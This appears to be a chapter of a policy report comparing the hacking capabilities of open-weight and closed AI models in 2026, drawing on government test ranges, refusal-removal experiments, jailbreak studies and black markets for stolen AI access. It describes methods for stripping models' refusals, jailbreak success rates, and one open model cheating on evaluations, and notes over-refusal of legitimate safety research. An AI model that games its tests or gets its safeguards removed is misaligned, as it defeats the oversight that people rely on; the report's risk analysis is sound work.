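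Refusals were only a minor obstacle. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), but AISI repeated the request until it complied.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking skill level with that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Testers also sent the model 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that stated no such purpose, over as many as 300 turns. So its refusals do little to stop an attacker who doesn't state such a purpose, even before anyone retrains the model.

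### Kimi K3 and the missing last step

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the two government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit first for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then for reading and writing memory it shouldn't have access to. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program.

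Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). All of Kimi K3's score was partial credit. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview if a single complete attack counts as catching up, but it had not matched Mythos Preview's reliability.

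Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same weakness. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to in early 2026. On the firm's hardest suite, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified result. Irregular attributed the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long operations, including recovery from setbacks, than to missing security knowledge.

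Kimi's exploit scores may be weak because Western safeguards kept the relevant skill out of its training. Developers often train a model partly on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival who collects Claude's answers would find few good exploits among them. If so, the filters slow the development of substitutes as well as turning away individual attackers. But Moonshot has not disclosed Kimi's training data, so this remains a hypothesis, and the next major open-weight release showed that a developer could give a model the skill anyway.

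### GLM-5.3: one model, three gaps

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and the company attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This method is well suited to writing exploits because a program can automatically check whether an exploit works.

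How far GLM-5.3 trails closed models depends heavily on the test. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports Z.ai's own scores as 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, combined many tests into one index in November and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier.

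| Test of GLM-5.3 | Closest closed model or period | Gap, counted from August |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Z.ai's own score | Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 2 months |
| ExploitBench, Z.ai's own score | just below Mythos Preview, April 2026 | a little over 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | frontier of January or February 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The top row deserves the least weight because developers choose which results to advertise. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 trailed Western models on other security and coding tests. The other two rows probably disagree because closed models improved abruptly in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. A model that scores slightly below Mythos Preview can therefore count as matching only a model released in February, although the difference in skill may be small.

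Independent testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September, and that in Anthropic's own tests it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. CAISI's agreement is useful because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had defended its restrictions by predicting this advance. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

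Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 violating instructions in separate evaluations, as Pogorelec (2026) described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. An automatic score can overstate a model's skill if nobody checks how the model reached its answers. Whether the model took a shortcut makes little difference to an attacker, provided the shortcut also exists on the victim's network.

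Testers disagree on whether open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general capability. Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months, which is shorter than its gap for hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, whose general capability matched a closed model from six months earlier and whose hacking skill matched one from four months earlier. The testers used different tests and covered only a few models, so the choice of tasks alone could produce a difference of two or three months.

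### June's frontier, available in the autumn

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, after reducing its offensive abilities. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, only to selected defenders.

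*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) compares the models on two cyber ranges. The first, "Doing Life", is a small company network with basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi finished in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in 2 of 10 and averaged step 19. In the second, "Doing Life Advanced", the model starts outside with no password, and the only way in is a vulnerable website. Kimi finished once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21, though the two did about equally well on average. Kimi refused nothing, and AISI didn't have to modify or jailbreak it.

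Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost as much, each compromised test network cost about $140 on average.

Neither model got through the third range, "Zero Energy", in 12 attempts each. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and that AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time. The designers planted a route through The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life but not through Zero Energy, so a model has to find a way in that its builders didn't know about.

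A week before the Kimi result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists these caveats: the model ran with its safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

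AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July, while the hacking skill available to everyone had risen. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, but closed models had already advanced with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's closed models during 2027.

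### How the tests tilt the comparison

All the government comparisons of 2026 tested the newest closed models with their outer safeguards off. They therefore measured V(A) in the substitution formula, which is the gain when nothing blocks the user, rather than what a member of the public can get from the model. The gap in months shows how far open-weight developers trail in building models that can hack. An attacker choosing between a closed model with its safeguards on and an open-weight model may already find the open-weight one better.

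A determined user might also get more out of open-weight models than these tests do. AISI did not tune its set-up for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro and thinks it slightly underestimated both. Attackers can spend weeks adjusting a downloaded model to one kind of job, and they can run it for longer. On The Last Ones, $85 paid for 100 million tokens from Opus 4.6 and would have bought about 185 million from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from V4-Pro. The extra tokens would not help some models, since one that has stalled at step 11 may stay there. But AISI found in the spring that the strongest models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

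When attempts cost little, repeating them can also make up for poor reliability. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent tries, because the chance that all 22 fail is 0.9²², or just under 10%. This would work in AISI's ranges, where no defender responds and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On a real network, a competent security team might end the attack after the first few failures. A model that reliably succeeds on its first try would then have a much larger advantage than the average scores suggest, so testing without defenders probably makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are.

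The absence of defenders also makes every model, open or closed, look more capable than it is. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evasion, practically the same as its predecessor's 51%, while its score on vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% to 100%. Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. Evasion is the skill that matters most against a watched network, but the newest models have improved least at it, and the AISI ranges barely test it.

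Open-weight models may do better on famous tests than on others. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 support this for programming. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a similar test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. But Kimi K3.1 Pro kept up with Mythos 5 on the December ranges, which were new and required long chains of actions. That is the best evidence so far that open-weight models are catching up on more than familiar tests.

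The comparison between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on very few runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%, and two in ten with a rate between 3% and 56%. Mythos 5 could be considerably better or worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this test might not detect the difference. AISI says it cannot rule out modest differences, and it did not compare the two at exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. The contrast on Zero Energy is much firmer, because at the same confidence level success in 12 of 12 runs implies a true rate above 73%, and failure in 12 of 12 implies a rate below 27%.

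ExploitBench is no longer useful for measuring the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model, so later closed models can't score higher, and open-weight models will appear to catch up as their scores near 100%. When testers rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months, Astra's score fell to 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones in training.

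The gap is smallest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. AISI counted Kimi K3.1 Pro from its October release, when it was available only through a hosted service. The weights came out in November, so anyone who wanted a private copy had to wait until roughly five to six months after Mythos 5.

### Who can run such a model

People who can download an open-weight model can't necessarily run it. Nathan Lambert raised this objection in his newsletter, Interconnects, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* divides a capability like that of Mythos into three parts: the weights, the software that gives the model tools, and the computers to run it on. An open-weight release supplies only the weights. Lambert guessed that a model of this class might have 8 trillion parameters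 and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $10,000 a day. He argued that releasing such a model would strengthen the best attackers but wouldn't arm every teenager with an internet connection.

He was right that size limits who can run these models privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but all of them have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At Lambert's prices, those chips cost about $3,500 a day. A successful ransomware group or an intelligence service could easily afford that, but it is far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

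The objection has weakened since April, mainly because models turned out not to need to be that large to hack well. GLM-5.3, which has 700 billion parameters, can build working exploits. By the same arithmetic, its weights fit on nine H100s, at about $900 a day. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did about as well as Mythos 5 when both used the same ordinary agent program and the tools of Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers. That is evidence against Lambert's suspicion that Mythos relied on special surrounding software.

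Most attackers wouldn't need to own or rent whole machines, because they can pay a hosting company by the token, as AISI did when a successful attack cost $42. This is less secret than running a private copy, since the host could in principle watch the traffic. Hardware is therefore an obstacle for an attacker who needs both a very large model and complete privacy.

### Why months do not measure harm

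A five-month gap could give an attacker using the closed model a large or small advantage, depending on how fast frontier models are improving.

AISI's own estimates show how much this matters. It tracks how long a hacking task can be before models no longer finish it with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Yellow's report. If growth is steady, closed models can handle tasks longer than open-weight models can by a factor of

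2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

The 2025 gap of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of 8 months give a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. The July 2026 gap of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months give a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. So the gap in months shrank, but the difference in skill, if anything, grew. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the trend of doubling every 4.7 months.

Harm also tends to increase in steps, because an exploit that almost works is useless to a criminal who wants to take over a machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a little under half of what the leading models achieved, but on arbitrary code execution the comparison was 0 to 20. The following month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI used to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. The overall gap changed little between July and August, but in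 August a free tool that produces working browser exploits became available.

A working exploit is only part of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), which describes the Firefox experiment, points out that an attacker must still get people to visit the malicious site. Someone then has to find valuable files, sell them or demand a ransom, and avoid arrest. No capability test measures how many people are able and willing to do all that, or how many of their targets have already installed the patch.

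People who accept the same measurements can therefore disagree completely about the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts how sceptics noticed in the spring that GPT-5.5 had launched without catastrophe, despite matching Mythos Preview on a range of tests. But OpenAI's public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence about unrestricted release. GLM-5.3 is a better test because its weights are public. In early October, more than a month after they came out, Lambert wrote that the model had crossed the Mythos threshold with little public sign that much had changed. He concluded that an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without being a disaster.

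A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October", along with more reports of break-ins. At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his view, but he admitted he was nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, because defenders also use AI to find vulnerabilities, and a rise in published flaws may mean that more are being fixed.

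## Uncensored versions, lenient services and resold access

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests, but most open-weight models are released with some trained refusals. An attacker who runs into them can switch to a copy altered to remove them, or to a hosting company with looser rules. Criminals also sell ready-made hacking assistants and stolen access to closed models such as Claude. Altered copies and lenient hosts raise V(S) in the substitution formula by making the substitute more useful. Stolen access lowers b, the cost of getting past a closed model's safeguards, because a ban matters less to someone who can cheaply buy another account.

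### Why refusals come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, including source code, manuals and security reports. A much shorter round of training then teaches the model to refuse certain requests. This changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is hard to remove something a model has already absorbed.

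A developer trains a model to refuse requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Even people who retrain a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weaken its refusals by accident.

In Anthropic's test, deliberately removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered one refused between 2% and 12%. The altered model did no worse on science questions, which is consistent with the refusals being largely separate from the model's knowledge. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same work for about $1,200. Most attackers would not have to pay for it, because other people posted altered copies online within days of the model's release.

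Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks, and these worked between 64% and 100% of the time. None worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of that difference comes from access. Vonk notes that two of the three need more control over the model than Anthropic's service gives its customers, so they couldn't be tried on Claude. The third needed no special access. It worked 64% of the time on GLM-5.3, but Claude refused it, so Claude's refusals also seem to be stronger.

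After announcing GLM-5.3, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. Anthropic still wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, since users could remove any safeguards Z.ai had added. He also points out that Anthropic benefits if people conclude that closed models are safer.

### A model with little to remove

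Some models refuse so little that an attacker doesn't need an uncensored version. In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

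This seems to conflict with CAISI's tests, in which GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. Benchmark tasks usually pose a technical problem without mentioning a crime, so SaferAI probably measured how the two models treat ambiguous work. If so, GLM-5.2 helps with ambiguous requests by default, while Opus 4.7 declines them. SaferAI's staff were doing legitimate safety research, so many of Opus 4.7's refusals were also false alarms of the kind honest testers complain about.

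Some closed models also refuse less firmly than Opus 4.7. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, but Z.ai can do so only for users of its own hosted service.

### Leaving the knowledge out

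Since refusals are easy to remove, some researchers have tried to keep models from ever learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the text before pretraining. In biology this has worked rather well. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. When they then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, the models resisted learning it far better than models protected by other methods. The filtering did not harm performance on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues add that it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

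O'Brien's team found that the filtered models could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it with the request, for instance through a search tool. A hacking agent normally has internet access, and much of what it needs, such as descriptions of known vulnerabilities and the patches for them, is public so that defenders can use it.

Filtering has also worked unevenly. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. One attempt with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer may notice such a failure only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

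Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, because attack and defence depend on so much of the same knowledge. Few people need a model at work that knows how to make a pathogen more contagious, but a programmer's assistant has to understand how software mishandles memory, how a website checks passwords and what a bug report means. Removing all of that knowledge would make the model safer, but few programmers would want to use it.

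Models can also learn to hack without training on text about hacking. eWeek concluded from GLM-5.3 that general coding systems can develop offensive capabilities faster than expected as training methods improve. Z.ai credited the model's progress to reinforcement learning, so removing hacking manuals from its pretraining text would probably have prevented little of it. A developer would also have to choose the reinforcement learning tasks carefully, but ordinary debugging exercises teach some of the same skills.

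### Making retraining harder

Another line of research leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards difficult to train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards, and reports that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2024) examines such claims and finds that these defences can easily look more durable than they are, because an attack slightly different from the one the designers tested may succeed. A preprint mentioned in Newsroom America's report on the dispute over open models (2026) found that no current approach withstands every kind of tampering.

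Casper and colleagues don't expect a permanent solution. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and retraining, so a defence can only make the work burdensome. How burdensome it must be depends on who is doing it. If removing GLM-5.3's refusals had cost $400,000 instead of $4,400, most criminals would have given up. But a rich group or a curious company might have paid, and it would have needed to share the result only once for everyone else to get it free. The defence would still have delayed wider access until then. The first copies without refusals were shared within days of GLM-5.3's release, so even a delay of several months would be a large improvement.

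### Free copies and lenient hosts

People have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Anyone can download these copies for free, often from the same websites that offer the originals. Many users have no criminal purpose and are simply tired of refusals. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 suggests that a carefully altered copy is about as capable as the original. Clumsy alterations can make a model worse. Users still need suitable hardware, though older and smaller models run on a good laptop.

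A website can delete an uncensored version of a model, and the developer can withdraw the original, but neither step affects the copies that people already have. There can be many such copies. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

Attackers without the hardware to run a model can pay a hosting company, which decides for itself whether to filter requests, keep records or ask customers who they are. Hosts can filter requests with free tools such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But a host that attracts customers by promising no restrictions has little reason to use them.

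Developers could in principle use their licences to make hosts more careful, but GLM-5.3's licence requires very little of them. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai only if its group has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Smaller hosts need no approval, and they are more likely to have no safety staff.

Hosted services are cheap and as capable as the models they run. In one session Vonk describes, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working chain of exploits. The run took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices. A hosted service has an operator with servers and a bank account, so if it breaks the law, the police can close it and payment companies can refuse to deal with it. But offering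 a permissive model is not in itself a crime in most places, and if a service is shut down, its customers can switch to another host the same day.

### What criminals sell

WormGPT set the pattern for criminal AI products. In mid-2023, its seller advertised it on a hacking forum as a chatbot without restrictions, for about €60 a month. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was already weak by 2023 standards. The seller closed the service that August, soon after the journalist Brian Krebs revealed who was behind it.

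Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under it and found that one ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed model Grok. The two looked similar to buyers, but xAI could disable the Grok version by closing the account it used, and Mistral could not do the same to the Mixtral version. Police could arrest the seller, but another seller could start again with the same model file.

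By October 2026 criminals were selling agents as well as chatbots. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI service. Bitsight also measured a 67% rise in talk about AI agents. Products like this save the buyer from having to set up an agent and find a model for it, but they can't supply more skill than the underlying model has. A tool that needs stolen keys also stops working when the keys do, unless the seller has more.

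### Stolen and resold accounts

Buyers of stolen access can use models whose weights have not been released. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market in credentials for such models, where the credentials' owners are billed for the buyers' use. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that some victims were billed more than $100,000 for a single day, and that some bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

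The sellers don't pay for the access they sell, so their prices are low. Chavanne (2026) reports in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* that the identity-security company Okta found discounts of 70% to 90%. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times about criminal markets with discounts of up to 97%, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. One service, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

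The credentials come mostly from malware that copies saved logins from people's browsers. Okta examined one collection of stolen data, posted on Telegram, from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of valid session tokens, which let a thief take over a logged-in session without a password or second check. Many of these were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, not specifically for AI. The collection contained only a few dozen API keys. Other sellers register fake accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit, then send their customers' requests through them. A service called Poison Claude apparently did this with credit from Amazon's cloud business. Okta was able to observe nearly 900 active users because the service had misconfigured its own system.

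Much of the resale trade serves demand in China, where American companies ban the use of Claude and ChatGPT, and has nothing to do with hacking. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access. They advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. An attacker can hide among these customers because the developer knows only the account, which many strangers may share. This makes one person's attack harder to recognise in the records.

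But requests from a resold account go through the same servers and filters as everyone else's, so a buyer who asks Fable 5 for an exploit should still get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. The buyer does avoid the identity check and most of the inconvenience of a ban. Hultquist's team found sellers who promise a free replacement if the AI company closes an account. Resale therefore weakens bans and monitoring much more than it weakens filtering.

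The exception is an account belonging to a vetted defender, for whom the filters are looser. There are fewer of these accounts and companies protect them better, but they are worth more to a thief. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating how a group of users had gained "unauthorised access" to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. Every organisation with trusted access, and each of its suppliers, is another place where access can leak.

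Closed developers have ways to fight this trade that don't exist for published weights. They can close accounts, reduce free credit and look for keys whose charges suddenly rise far above normal. Customers can cancel a stolen key and set a spending limit, which would have prevented most of a $1 million bill. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the US government also has the means to pursue resellers. These measures probably won't end the trade while stolen logins are plentiful, but sellers have to pay to replace each closed account. If replacements become expensive enough, sellers will reduce their discounts and stop offering guarantees.

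Some thieves steal computing power instead of accounts. Hultquist said that criminals and state-backed groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victims' expense. This gets them around the cost of hardware, which otherwise limits who can use a large open-weight model in private. A victim who notices the bill can remove the intruders, but the intruders still have the weights and can load them onto the next server they break into.

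## States as builders and regulators of hacking models

A government that wants AI for hacking can hire a contractor, have its own engineers retrain a model, or pressure a developer within its borders, so it has little need for stolen accounts or rented chatbots. Only governments can forbid a developer to publish a model, and in 2026 both the United States and China drew up rules on AI that can hack.

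### What the public record contains

Offensive hacking programmes are secret, so outsiders know about them mainly from budgets, contracts, leaks and the reports of victims and AI companies. The US budget law of July 2025 set aside $250 million to expand AI work at Cyber Command, which conducts the military's hacking operations, and $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific. The law doesn't specify what either sum should buy. In November 2025, Forbes reported that Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that advertised software for automating operations against hundreds of targets at once. The Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, but these covered national-security work in general, so they reveal little about hacking.

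China publishes no comparable budget lines. Documents from the private contractor i-Soon, which appeared online in February 2024, showed that it sold hacking services and stolen data to Chinese police and security agencies. They contain little about AI, but they suggest that small commercial firms would be among the users of any hacking model. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of discovering them. The state may therefore learn of more flaws as AI finds them, even if no official uses the model.

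The evidence for North Korea is even weaker. In March 2025 the Seoul-based outlet Daily NK, citing an anonymous source, reported that the country's military intelligence agency was setting up a centre for AI-assisted hacking.

Outsiders know more about the commercial models that state hackers use than about the ones states build. In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that it linked to groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had used its models mostly for research, translation and debugging. Anthropic attributed a 2025 espionage campaign, run largely with Claude, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for searching an infected machine. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group of Russian military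 intelligence. The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts open-weight models.

These cases are a skewed sample. AI companies can report only on their own customers, and no outside company can see what a state agency does with a model it runs on its own machines. The record probably overstates how much states depend on commercial models, and it contains far more about Western governments' adversaries than about those governments.

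### First in line for withheld models

Agencies can also get access to models that the public can't use. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA protects sensitive government systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so the official who judges a model's danger also heads an agency that might want to use it.

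During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who accesses them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order calls for restrictions on use but leaves the details to be worked out. Anthropic promised early access so that officials could evaluate its models and test their safeguards, which does not amount to permission to spy with them. The public cannot check where an agency draws the line between testing and spying.

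### Why refusals hardly bind a state

In the top row of the substitution table, a criminal lost 35 because of restraint. An intelligence service would lose less, because it already owns the hardware and has engineers who can tune a downloaded model for months. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the restricted model is worth 100 to the service, the free one is worth 90, and switching loses it 1. Its total loss is then 11. A service with its own stock of exploits and experienced hackers can also do more without any AI, which reduces the loss further.

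Governments can easily afford to remove a model's refusals and run it privately. Training a frontier model from scratch is far more expensive, and few states could do it. But an intelligence service can instead take published weights and continue training them on its own exploits and records of past operations. No company has such material, and a model trained on it might surpass the original at the service's own work.

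A government may also demand help from a developer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first, though it is far from clear that the president could use this power to make a developer remove a model's safeguards. Governments can also apply less formal pressure. In February 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the limits the company set on military use of Claude. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions the designation as one reason some people suspected that the government was singling out the company when it restricted Fable and Mythos that June.

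AI companies' restraint matters more to states that have no leading developer. Russia, Iran and North Korea all have capable hackers, and groups linked to each of them have used foreign models. Their access increasingly depends on whether Chinese companies publish model weights. Anthropic can ban an Iranian account, but the ban hinders the user less as Chinese models catch up. China's own hackers had domestic alternatives in 2025 and one group still chose Claude, which suggests that it considered the closed model's quality worth the risk of discovery. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on test networks, such a group has less reason to take that risk.

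### Nineteen days without Fable

The most forceful government action of 2026 targeted a developer that was already restricting its models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The restriction extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

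The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. That law lets officials privately tell a company that a certain export needs a licence because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such notices to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, but had never applied one to all foreigners.

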